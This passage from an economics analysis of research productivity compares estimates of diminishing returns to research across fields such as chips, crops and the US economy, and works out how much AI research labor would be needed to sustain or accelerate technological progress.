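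Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that policies to expand the market, such as subsidies for solar electricity, contributed about 60 percent of the whole decline. This figure overlaps with the one for research, because they assume that companies did half of the research and did it because the market was growing. With less demand, plants would also have been smaller.

### How production changes the returns to research

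An estimate of r is too high if it includes savings that came from production rather than research. Suppose the cost of a product falls 10 percent a year while research effort grows 5 percent a year, with λ = 1. Then r is 2 if research caused the whole decline, but only 1 if production caused half of it, because research then lowered the cost by only 5 percent a year.

The table shows the research effort needed to speed up the decline in costs from 10 to 15 percent a year if production keeps growing at its old rate and research gets harder only because of progress made by research. Without the speedup, effort would grow 2.7-fold in 20 years.

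| Share of the original decline due to research | r | Immediate rise in effort | Effort growth after that | Total rise after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1.5-fold | 7.5% a year | 6.7-fold |
| Half | 1 | 2-fold | 10% a year | 15-fold |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 3-fold | 15% a year | 60-fold |

A planner who used an r of 2 when the true value was 1 would hire fewer than half the researchers needed by the end of the period, and costs would fall 12.5 percent a year instead of 15. If production caused the entire decline in costs, extra researchers would make no difference unless they found a way to increase production.

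Research can increase production indirectly by lowering costs, which attracts buyers. In Nordhaus's model, with a b of 0.2 and a price response of 1, each extra percentage point by which research cuts yearly costs eventually becomes 1.25 points. This makes research more valuable than the table suggests, but only if factories can expand to meet the extra demand.

For computing hardware, how much of the fall in costs is credited to research rather than production could matter a great deal. The *GATE* model's r of 5.2 comes from a period when chip production was also growing. At that value, permanently doubling research effort would eventually cut the cost of computing to 1/37 of what it would otherwise have been. If production had caused half of the past decline, as the wartime estimates suggest for military goods, r would be 2.6 and the same doubling would cut the cost to about 1/6.

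## Why the estimates differ between fields

Estimates of β for individual fields range from about 0.2 for computer chips to 7.2 for corn. The table lists the main estimates by Bloom and colleagues, all based on the fall in research productivity and assuming λ = 1. Effort is research spending divided by the graduate wage, except for the two diseases, where it is the number of publications.

An asterisk marks a β from the 2017 working paper. The published version has almost the same rates of decline for those rows. A dagger marks a β calculated from the Bloom and colleagues appendix after removing the extra percentage point that its deflator adds to wage growth.

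| Field | Output | Research counted | Years | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Transistors per chip | Chip and equipment firms | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Chips | Industry TFP | Chip firms | 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4† | 2.5 |
| Listed firms | Market value | Each firm's own | 3 decades, 1980–2015 | 9.2% | 0.9* | 1.1 |
| Listed firms | Sales | Each firm's own | 3 decades, 1980–2015 | 11.1% | 1.1* | 0.9 |
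| Listed firms | Sales per worker | Each firm's own | 3 decades, 1980–2015 | 4.5% | 1.1* | 0.9 |
| Listed firms | Employment | Each firm's own | 3 decades, 1980–2015 | 14.5% | 1.8* | 0.6 |
| US farms | TFP | US farm research | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2† | 0.45 |
| Cotton | Yield | Narrow | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5* | 0.40 |
| US economy | TFP | Intellectual property investment | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
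| US farms | TFP | Global farm research | 1980–2010 | 5.5% | 3.3† | 0.30 |
| Wheat | Yield | Wide | 1969–2009 | 3.3% | 3.7* | 0.27 |
| Soybeans | Yield | Wide | 1969–2009 | 4.4% | 3.8* | 0.26 |
| Corn | Yield | Wide | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5* | 0.22 |
| Soybeans | Yield | Narrow | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 6.3* | 0.16 |
| Wheat | Yield | Narrow | 1969–2009 | 6.1% | 6.8* | 0.15 |
| Corn | Yield | Narrow | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2* | 0.14 |
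| Cotton | Yield | Wide | 1969–2009 | rose 1.3% | −0.9* | none |
| New drugs | Approvals | Drug companies | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | none | none |
| All cancers | Years of life saved | Publications | 1975–2006 | 0.6% | none | none |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | Publications | 1968–2011 | 3.7% | none | none |

The last column is the returns ratio r.

Among the rows with a β, excluding cotton's negative estimate, research productivity fell by 3.3 to 14.5 percent a year, only about a fourfold range. Output growth ranged from 0.9 percent a year for wheat yields to 35 percent for transistor counts, almost a 40-fold range. The wide range of β therefore comes mostly from output growth. Research productivity fell about 1.5 times as fast for corn as for chips, but transistor counts grew about 25 times as fast as corn yields.

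### How the choice of unit changes β

Output growth depends on what economists decide to count. Suppose one economist tracks a technology by A and another tracks it by B, where B = A^k and k is a positive number. If k is 2, B is the square of A, and if k is 1/3, B is its cube root. The logarithm of B is k times the logarithm of A, so B always grows k times as fast:

growth of B = k × growth of A = k × θ × A^(−β) × S^λ

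Replacing A with B^(1/k) gives an idea production function for B:

growth of B = (k × θ) × B^(−β/k) × S^λ

The economist who uses B therefore gets β/k instead of β, but the same λ. Research productivity is k times as high in every year, so it still falls at the same yearly rate.

The table applies this to chips.

| Output measure | k | Yearly growth | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
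| Transistor count | 1 | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Square root of the count | 1/2 | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.4 |
| Cube root of the count | 1/3 | 12% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| 36th root of the count | 1/36 | 1% | 6.8% | 7.2 |

Chips would have the same β as corn if progress were measured by the 36th root of the transistor count, though nobody would use that measure in practice. All four rows describe the same industry and lead to the same predictions. With a β of 0.2, permanently doubling research effort eventually raises the transistor count 32-fold compared with its old path. With a β of 0.6, it raises the cube root of the count 3.2-fold, which is the same result. It is a mistake to estimate β with one measure of progress and apply it to another, such as using the 0.2 from transistor counts to predict the economic value of computing.

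Changing the unit in this way cannot turn a positive β into a negative one. Bloom and colleagues make a related argument about errors in measuring output. Research effort typically grew 5 to 7 percent a year, doubling every 10 to 15 years. If research productivity had stayed constant, the true growth rate of output would have doubled just as often. Understating growth by the same amount every year would not hide such an acceleration.

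Adding one percentage point to measured annual growth would change β most in slow-growing fields. If corn yields had grown 2.4 percent a year instead of 1.4 percent, dividing the growth of narrow research effort by yield growth would give a β of 3.3 instead of 5.7. Adding one point to the growth of transistor counts would leave the estimate for chips at 0.2.

### Chips and farms on the same scale

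A fair comparison between fields requires a unit that means the same thing in each. Total factor productivity (TFP) comes close, because a 1 percent rise means 1 percent more output from the same inputs, whether the output is semiconductors or corn.

For the chip industry, Bloom and colleagues take TFP growth from a database of US manufacturing industries, smooth it and compare it with research effort five years earlier. Their estimates of β imply that TFP grew roughly 15 percent a year, less than half as fast as transistor counts.

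Bloom and colleagues calculate the result with and without research by equipment makers. One reason to exclude this research is that equipment makers belong to a separate industry. But if the price of a new machine does not reflect its full value to chipmakers, some of the benefit appears in the chip industry's TFP, and the research behind it should be counted. In the four versions they report, research productivity fell by 3.2 to 6.1 percent a year, which implies a β between 0.2 and 0.4 at 15 percent TFP growth.

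| Comparison | β for corn or farms | β for chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields (narrow research) and transistor counts | 7.2 | 0.2 | 36 |
| Corn yields (wide research) and transistor counts | 4.5 | 0.2 | 23 |
| TFP in both, global farm research | 3.3 | 0.4 | 8 |
| TFP in both, US farm research | 2.2 | 0.4 | 6 |

Most of the original gap disappears, but β is still six to eight times as high for farms as for chips. With the lowest estimate for chip TFP, the ratio would be about 10 to 15. The difference in dates hardly matters, since the chip data cover 1975 to 2011 and the farm data cover much of the same period, either 1970 to 2007 or 1980 to 2010.

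Part of the remaining gap may come from errors in measuring chip prices or from savings due to larger production volumes. But ideas plausibly do run out faster in some fields than in others. Engineers could shrink transistors enormously before reaching the size of atoms, while a cornfield receives a limited amount of sunlight and water.

### Differences in effort, duplication and dates

The definition of research effort can matter as much as the unit of output. Clancy gives a simplified example in which US agricultural research stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 2008 while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 to 150. Yield growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year, so research productivity fell by a third while yields rose by half, which gives a β of 1. Counting only research on corn seed gives a β of 7.2. Total agricultural research includes much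 that is unrelated to corn, so a β of 1 is probably too low if corn's share of that research was rising.

Bloom and colleagues tried to match each output to the research most likely to affect it. They chose yield per acre over yield per farmer because tractors and GPS strongly affect how much one farmer can grow. They also considered whether researchers were working to make poorer land productive, which would lower average yields and make β look too high. But the area planted with some crops shrank, and land quality would have had to decline implausibly fast to explain the results. State-level data led to the same conclusion.

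Assuming that λ is 1 matters little if its true value is the same in every field. If λ is 3/4, the rates of decline in the working paper imply a β of about 0.15 for chips and 5.7 for narrow corn research, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The only result that changes sign is the one for cancer research measured by publications, where research productivity rises 0.4 percent a year instead of falling 0.6 percent.

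Differences in λ between fields would matter much more, because in steady growth the estimates measure β/λ, not β. Two fields with a true β of 1 would have estimates of 1 and 4 if λ were 1 in the first and 1/4 in the second.

Different periods can also produce different estimates. In a 2018 presentation, Bloom and colleagues reported that the number of American researchers grew 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002 and 2.1 percent from 2002 to 2014. TFP in private business grew 1.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.7 percent from 2003 to 2015. Dividing researcher growth by TFP growth gives a β of about 2.7 for the earlier period and 3.0 for the later one. In manufacturing, TFP growth fell from 1.6 to 0.2 percent a year, which raises β from 2.0 to 10.5. These figures are rough, because the dates do not quite match and the researcher counts cover all industries. Still, a slump in one sector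 can change its β more than most choices of method do.

### Why some industries improve faster

Even with perfect data, β would probably differ between industries. Ngai and Samaniego (2011), in *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, study these differences with a growth model in which industries vary in their production functions, how they produce knowledge, and consumer demand. They find that long-run differences in productivity growth and research intensity mainly reflect how industries produce knowledge, specifically how much capital research needs, how far knowledge spills over, and how quickly returns to research diminish.

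An earlier draft of *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (Ngai and Samaniego, 2008) attributes differences in productivity growth mainly to how much new knowledge builds on old knowledge. Where it builds heavily on old knowledge, β in the idea production function is low. If each advance in chips makes the next one easier to design, for example, that offsets some of the increase in difficulty.

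If research effort grows 4 percent a year in every industry and λ is 1, an industry with a β of 0.4 improves 10 percent a year, and one with a β of 4 improves 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a high β may explain slow progress in the speed of airplanes, and perhaps in education.

The comparison table fits this explanation, since effort growth varies much less between fields than output growth does. But this is weak confirmation, because economists calculate β from those same growth rates. Any unmeasured cause of fast progress, such as help from another industry, would also lower the estimate of β.

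### Fields that lack research data

The fields in the table are not a random sample, because Bloom and colleagues needed good measures of both output and research effort. They also considered the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, the price of light, the efficiency of solar panels and the price of sequencing a human genome. They dropped these cases because they could not measure the research effort.

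The missing cases might have extended the range at both ends. The price of genome sequencing fell extremely fast. If sequencing per dollar doubled every year while research effort grew 20 percent a year, β would be about 0.3. Ordinary airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Dividing the growth in research effort by almost no growth in speed would give an enormous β, though partly because engineers chose to work on fuel economy instead.

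Estimating returns requires long records of research spending, so the sample also favors established fields. The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, and productivity may also rise early on in other fields. If so, estimates from this sample overstate diminishing returns in new fields.

### Why field estimates do not average to a national one

Averaging the estimates would not solve these problems, because the result depends on the method. The simple average of 0.2 and 7.2 is 3.7, but averaging their returns ratios, 5 and 0.14, gives 2.57, which corresponds to a β of 0.39. Even for crops alone, Bloom and colleagues summarized the evidence with a β of 4.8, while the simple average of the eight crop estimates in the table is 4.2.

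A meaningful average would also have to weight each field by its share of the economy. Suppose an economy has a fast field with a β of 0.4 and a slow one with a β of 3, both measured by TFP. Research effort grows 4 percent a year in each, so the fast field improves 10 percent a year and the slow one 1.33 percent.

| Fast field's share of the economy | Total TFP growth | Economy-wide β | Weighted average of the two βs |
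|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.77% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 2% | 1.51% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Weighting the returns ratios by each field's share gives the correct total here only because effort grows at the same rate in both fields. The economy-wide β rises when the fast field shrinks from 5 to 2 percent of the economy, even though research has not become harder in either field.

Similar shifts happen in real economies. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the US slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving between regions less often, neither of which has much to do with how hard it is to find ideas.

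An average of existing fields also leaves out new ones, where researchers can avoid the diminishing returns of older fields. The US estimate of 3.1 suggests that new fields have fallen far short of offsetting those diminishing returns, but the field estimates alone could not show this. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that growing variety within a field, such as more kinds of corn, could make its research look harder than it is.

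Data on many industries can help show whether diminishing returns explain a national slowdown. In *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) link company accounts to industry totals to examine whether the slowdown was widespread or concentrated. They also ask whether companies spent less on research or got less from it. If ideas are getting harder to find, they expect a slowdown in all firms and industries, perhaps roughly in proportion to each one's research intensity.

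The idea production function also predicts a widespread slowdown, even when β differs greatly between industries. If research effort stopped growing in the two-field economy above, growth after 25 years would be half its initial rate in both fields, falling from 10 to 5 percent in one and from 1.33 to 0.67 percent in the other. Both slow by the same proportion because, in steady growth with λ = 1, β times output growth equals effort growth, which was 4 percent in both fields. A slowdown concentrated in a few industries would therefore need another explanation, such as slower growth of research effort in those industries.

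## How much AI research labor each estimate implies

β alone does not determine how much research labor a field needs. Wheat has a β of 3.7 and chips a β of only 0.2, yet chips need faster growth in research to keep improving at their usual rate, because that rate is so much higher. The labor needed depends on β and the rate of progress together:

required effort growth = β × growth of A / λ

Each estimate implies how fast total research effort, by people and AI systems combined, must grow each year to keep a technology improving at a chosen rate. If λ = 1 and the chosen rate is the past average, the required growth equals the rate at which research productivity fell. The unit of output doesn't affect the result, because squaring the output measure halves β and doubles the growth rate of A, and the two changes cancel.

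One unit of AI labor can be defined as the amount that contributes as much to research as one effective researcher. An effective researcher is an amount of spending, so the unit includes a share of laboratories and instruments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that labor makes up about 70 percent of US research spending. An AI system that does a scientist's thinking without a laboratory therefore supplies less than one unit.

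### Keeping up the old pace

If required effort grows at rate g, total effort after T years must be exp(g × T) times today's level. The table applies this formula to four of the rates of decline in the working paper by Bloom and colleagues, using the wide definition of research for wheat and the narrow one for corn. The last two columns show how much of the total AI would have to supply after 20 years if it supplies none today and human research effort grows 1 or 4 percent a year.

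| Field | Required effort growth | Years for effort to double | Total effort after 20 years | AI share, human effort +1% | AI share, human effort +4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 3.3% | 21 | 1.9 times | 37% | none |
| US economy | 5.3% | 13 | 2.9 times | 58% | 23% |
| Chips | 6.8% | 10 | 3.9 times | 69% | 43% |
| Corn | 9.9% | 7 | 7.2 times | 83% | 69% |

The 5.3 percent figure for the US economy comes from the working paper's summary table. The main text gives 5.1 percent, which would lower the 20-year multiple from 2.9 to 2.8.

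The AI share comes from subtracting human effort from the total:

AI share = 1 − exp(−(g − human effort growth) × T)

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and needs research effort to grow 5 percent a year, while its human workforce grows 1 percent a year. After one year, the gap is about 400 researchers. After 20 years, the field needs about 27,200 effective researchers and has 12,200 people, so AI has to supply the other 15,000, or 55 percent of the total.

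The share of research that AI would have to supply depends heavily on how fast the number of human researchers grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in the number of effective human researchers at 4 percent a year at most, and notes that population growth, now about 1 percent and falling, eventually limits it. After 20 years, AI would have to supply less than a quarter of US research if that number grew at 4 percent a year, and more than half if it grew at 1 percent.

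These multiples are modest. Even for corn, AI labor equal to six times today's human workforce would be enough to keep yields growing at their average past rate for 20 years. But US productivity now grows more slowly than it used to. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* puts its growth at 0.8 percent a year over the decade before the paper's publication. With a β of 3.4, maintaining that rate requires effort to grow by only 2.7 percent a year. Returning to 1.5 percent would take an immediate 1.9-fold increase in effort, and about 5.4 times today's effort after 20 years.

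### Making progress faster

Speeding up research requires more labor for two reasons. Suppose a technology is to improve m times as fast as before. The growth rate of A is proportional to S^λ, so effort first has to jump by a factor of m^(1/λ). A then rises m times as fast, which also makes research get harder m times as fast, so effort has to keep growing at m × g a year. After T years, effort relative to today is:

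m^(1/λ) × exp(m × T × g)

For a century of progress in ten years, m and T are both 10. In the US case with λ = 1, effort jumps tenfold and then grows 53 percent a year, compounded continuously. After ten years it is 10 × exp(5.3), or about 2,000, times today's level.

| Field | Rise in effort over a century at the old pace | Effort needed by the end of a century in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 27-fold | 270 times today's |
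| US economy | 200-fold | 2,000 times today's |
| Chips | 900-fold | 9,000 times today's |
| Corn | 20,000-fold | 200,000 times today's |

Most of the increase in the last column would eventually be needed anyway. A century of US productivity growth at the old pace would raise required effort 200-fold, and compressing it into a decade multiplies that by only another ten. With λ = 1, the total number of researcher-years is the same on both paths, about 3,800 times what the country now uses in a year, because the fast path uses ten times as many researchers for a tenth of the time.

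If λ is below 1, speeding up research wastes labor. The initial jump becomes 21.5-fold at a λ of 3/4. At a λ of 1/2 it becomes 100-fold, which raises the US total from 2,000 to 20,000. At 0.2, the average in one meta-analysis, the jump alone would be 100,000-fold. In steady growth, λ doesn't affect the rest of the formula, because g equals the observed growth of effort for any λ.

AI labor would probably grow gradually instead of jumping tenfold at once. For λ = 1, the table shows how many years of progress at the old pace a field would make in one decade if total effort started at today's level and grew at a constant rate.

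| Field | Effort doubles every year | Effort grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 118 years | 370 years |
| US economy | 82 years | 239 years |
| Chips | 68 years | 190 years |
| Corn | 50 years | 134 years |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses fivefold growth as its conservative scenario for AI research effort in the decade after AI does as much research as people do. The scenario assumes that AI companies can no longer scale up their largest training runs and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. At that rate, every field in the table makes more than a century of progress, and with a λ of 0.5 the range is still 106 to 253 years. With a λ of 0.2, the US economy would make only about 55 years of progress.

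The results differ much less between fields here than in the previous table. Making a century of progress in ten years takes over 700 times as much effort for corn as for wheat, but the same growth in effort produces about a third as much progress for corn as for wheat. When labor grows fivefold a year, a field that needs ten times as much labor reaches the same point only about a year and a half later.

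All these calculations assume that research caused all past progress. Where larger production volumes caused part of it, research effort would have to grow more to achieve the same speedup.

### Doubling research effort once

Permanently doubling research effort eventually raises A by a factor of 2^(λ/β) relative to its path without the doubling. This factor depends on β itself, not on β multiplied by the rate of progress, so the fields rank differently.

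| Field | β | Gain in A after ten years | Eventual gain in A | Years until half the extra growth is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 7.2 | 7% | 10% | 4 |
| Wheat | 3.7 | 7% | 21% | 12 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 11% | 23% | 8 |
| Chips | 0.2 | 7.4-fold | 32-fold | 6 |

These gains are calculated for research effort that doubles at the start and then continues to grow at g, with λ equal to 1. Chips gain far more from a single doubling than the US economy does, even though they require faster growth in effort just to keep their pace. The growth rate g is enough for planning how to keep progress steady, but deciding where to put a fixed amount of AI labor requires β. Even with β, the gains are not directly comparable across fields, because 10 percent more corn per acre may be worth more than a much larger percentage increase in transistors.

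The last column uses a formula from Jones for the time growth takes to move halfway back to its long-run rate. After a doubling of effort with λ = 1, that time is 0.405 divided by g. The adjustment is much slower in Jones's own example for chips, where growth takes about 200 years to fall halfway from 2 percent to 1 percent with a β of 0.2. He assumes long-run growth of 1 percent a year and notes that faster growth would shorten the adjustment. At the 35 percent growth rate of transistor counts, it takes six years.

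### Which assumptions change the answer most

An error of one percentage point in required effort growth changes the 20-year multiple by a factor of 1.2. It changes the multiple for achieving a century of progress in ten years by a factor of 2.7, because the error accumulates over a hundred years' worth of progress.

| Assumption changed | Example | 20 years at the old pace | A century in ten years |
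|---|---|---|---|
| Field definition | Corn, wide research instead of narrow | 7.2 → 3.5 | 200,000 → 4,900 |
| Field definition | Chips, narrow count instead of baseline | 3.9 → 2.6 | 9,000 → 1,200 |
| λ | US economy, 0.5 instead of 1 | no change | 2,000 → 20,000 |
| Output slowdown | Corn, slowdown had other causes | 7.2 → 4.8 | 200,000 → 24,000 |
| Output slowdown | Wheat, slowdown had other causes | 1.9 → 1.4 | 270 → 55 |
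| Deflator | Corn, GDP per person instead of graduate wage | 7.2 → 5.7 | 200,000 → 58,000 |

The target speed affects the labor estimate more than any of these. Over ten years, the US economy needs 1.7 times today's research effort to keep the old pace, 6 times to double it, 71 times to go five times as fast, and 2,000 times to go ten times as fast. The choice between five and ten times the old pace changes the estimate more than the choice of deflator does.

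Erdil and colleagues explain that counts of research often grow faster when the field is defined narrowly, especially if the field is new, because they start from a lower base. For a chess program, a narrow count might include only the people working on the best few engines, while a broad one might include everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. An analyst who plans to add AI labor to a narrow field should use the narrow count only if the research outside that field would have grown anyway.

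Slower output growth accounts for nearly half of the fall in wheat research productivity. If weather or farm prices caused the slowdown, required effort growth is only 1.7 percent, the rate at which effort actually grew. If the slowdown happened because research got harder, g also depends on λ, because a field with a low λ needs more extra effort to make up for the lost growth. With a λ of 0.5, required effort growth for wheat would be 4.9 percent instead of 3.3 percent.

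The choice of deflator usually changes the answer less, but the change can still be large. In their census sample of American manufacturers, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 7.8 percent a year when they measured effort by spending and 6.0 percent when they counted scientists. That difference would change the labor needed for a century of progress in ten years by a factor of six.

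Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' ability declines by 1.2 percent a year as their number grows. Copies of an AI system don't become less able as they multiply, so it makes sense to subtract this decline for AI labor. This would reduce the US requirement for a century of progress in ten years from 2,000 to about 600 times today's effort.

λ is unusual because its rank depends on the goal. It has no effect on the effort needed to keep up steady growth, but for a tenfold speedup it can change the answer as much as the definition of the field does.

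### If research productivity has not fallen

Some patent data show no decline in patents per researcher. If each patent is a proportional improvement, β is zero, and the current workforce could keep up the old pace indefinitely without growing. Any AI labor would then speed progress up. With λ = 1, a century of progress in ten years would take ten times today's effort, so AI would have to supply nine times as much as people do now. The study by Fort and colleagues finds an exponent of 0.48 for the response of a firm's patents to its own research. With λ = 0.48, the same speedup would take about 120 times today's effort.

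If each patent instead adds one unit to a growing stock, research still gets harder in percentage terms. With a β of 0.5 and a stock that grows 2 percent a year, research effort must grow 1 percent a year to maintain that rate. Making a century of progress in ten years then takes 27 times today's effort if λ = 1.

These low figures are for producing patents, and they apply to economic growth only if patents still raise productivity as much as before. If ideas have instead become harder to sell, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests, keeping growth constant by research alone would still take as much extra labor as Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply. Removing whatever keeps the ideas off the market might take far fewer resources.

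### Parameters in work on AI and research

Several studies of AI and growth use these estimates, but they choose different parameters. The table puts their choices into the same two formulas.

| Work | λ | β | Growth of A | Required effort growth | 20 years at the old pace | A century in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | 1 | 3.4 | 1.5% | 5.3% | 2.9 | 2,000 |
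| Jones | 1 | 3 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.8 | 200 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.25% | 4.0% | 2.2 | 1,200 |
| *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5% (assumed) | 1.9% | 1.5 | 2,100 |
| *GATE*, computing hardware | 0.4 | 0.077 | 27.5% | about 5% | about 2.7 | about 50,000 |

Jones's estimate implies the least AI research labor for a century of progress in ten years, partly because he credits ideas with only 1.0 percentage point of annual growth, after subtracting 0.3 points for better allocation of resources. He sets the returns ratio at one third, a value consistent with his earlier work, rather than estimating it from these data, and says other values are possible. With labor force growth of 1 percent a year, this means the share of workers doing research must have risen 2 percent a year. If that share stopped rising, AI would have to supply a third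 of all research effort after 20 years to keep ideas contributing as much to growth as before.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes both λ and β from the published article by Bloom and colleagues and rounds past effort growth to 4 percent. It concludes that a century of progress in a decade needs at least a 600-fold increase in effort. That figure is the initial jump of 21.5 multiplied by ten years of 40 percent growth, compounded annually. Compounding continuously, as in the formula above, gives about 1,200. If effort rose smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it would have to grow about 120 percent a year, reaching 2,700 times today's level. The paper's own numerical estimate of that growth rate is around 100 percent a year.

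The difference hardly affects the paper's conclusion, because its conservative scenario has research effort rising ten-million-fold in a decade. The paper calculates that this would produce over 300 years of progress, while the same function with smooth fivefold growth each year gives about 280.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* takes its λ and β from a survey of earlier estimates, many of them based on patents. The effort it implies for a century of progress in ten years is almost the same as that implied by Bloom and colleagues' estimates, but for a different reason. With a β of 0.5, ideas get harder to find only slowly, and a century of progress raises required effort less than sevenfold. With a λ of 0.4, however, going ten times as fast immediately requires 316 times the effort. The two sets of parameters imply very different amounts of effort for just keeping up the old pace.

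The paper's main argument is that ideas grow faster when equipment takes a larger share of research costs, because computers can multiply faster than people and faster growth pays for more of them. From data on two computer vision tasks, it estimates that a research organization using deep learning would spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing, whereas equipment takes 3 to 20 percent of university research budgets in most US science and engineering fields. In the paper's model, raising equipment's share from 10 to 29 percent increases the long-run growth of ideas about 1.7-fold, without any AI system replacing a researcher.

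The hardware requirement in *GATE*, which uses Davidson's returns ratio of 5.2, is so high mostly because λ is 0.4. With λ = 1 and the same returns ratio, making a century of progress in ten years would take about 1,500 times today's research effort.

Research on AI software examines whether progress can supply the labor needed to sustain it. Under full automation, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the supply of research labor, while keeping the old pace requires 2^(1/r) times as much labor. That is 1.44 times with Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, but slightly more than twice with their other estimate of 0.96. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of acceleration at roughly even, based on the software estimates by Erdil and colleagues and an analysis by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill.

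### Work that labor cannot replace

The requirements above assume that equipment and experiments grow along with AI labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers what happens if they don't. It gives thinking a 70 percent weight in research effort, and gives physical work and equipment the other 30 percent. If the physical part stays fixed, the required multiple of thinking is the required multiple of total effort raised to the power 1/0.7. For the US economy, keeping the old pace for 20 years would then take 4.5 times as much thinking instead of 2.9. A century of progress in ten years would take about 52,000 times as much instead of 2,000.

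Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that enough research labor can replace any amount of equipment. In the example based on estimates by Growiec and colleagues, adding researchers without adding equipment could never increase the output of ideas more than eightfold. A tenfold speedup would therefore require more equipment, however many AI researchers there were.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and theoretical work could advance quickly even if medicine did not, so average progress would still be high. They add that AI researchers could plan each experiment far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that high returns would attract investment in equipment and, later, robots to run it. The argument about average progress is the weakest, as they partly concede, because a sector that becomes very productive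 can shrink as a share of the economy. Better planning could clearly save many experiments, but nobody has measured how many.

Research can also be limited by time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an alternative function, suggested by Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of research effort. Each doubling of effort then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. If a small increase in effort raises growth as much under this function as under the standard one with a λ of 3/4, a tenfold speedup takes about 160,000 times as much effort, compared with 21.5 times under the standard function. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The two functions would be hard to distinguish using data from periods when effort grew a few percent a year.

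Alston and Pardey emphasize the delays between research and results, which are especially serious for rapid speedups. If a new wheat variety takes ten years to breed and reach farmers, no amount of extra breeding this year can raise this decade's harvests. The figure of 270 times today's effort for wheat assumes results arrive immediately.

Rising prices may also limit how much research a budget can buy. Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling spending does not necessarily double real research effort, particularly when spending is already large. If AI companies and laboratories all tried to buy a thousand times as much computing power, its price would rise, at least until manufacturers built more factories. A budget calculated at today's prices would then buy less AI labor than planned.

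The largest calculations also extrapolate far beyond the data. In the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold over about 70 years, while achieving a century of progress in ten years would require a 2,000-fold rise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts about ten million human researchers worldwide, so a 2,000-fold rise would mean the equivalent of 20 billion researchers.

A century of progress at past rates is also a much larger gain in some fields than in others. It would make wheat yields about 2.5 times as high, corn yields four times as high and US productivity 4.5 times as high. The number of transistors on a chip would double 50 more times, to more than a quadrillion times today's count. A chip that has 100 billion transistors today would then need about two liters of silicon, even if each transistor were a single atom. Long before then, β for transistor counts would have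 to rise far above 0.2, and the estimate of 9,000 times today's effort would no longer apply.
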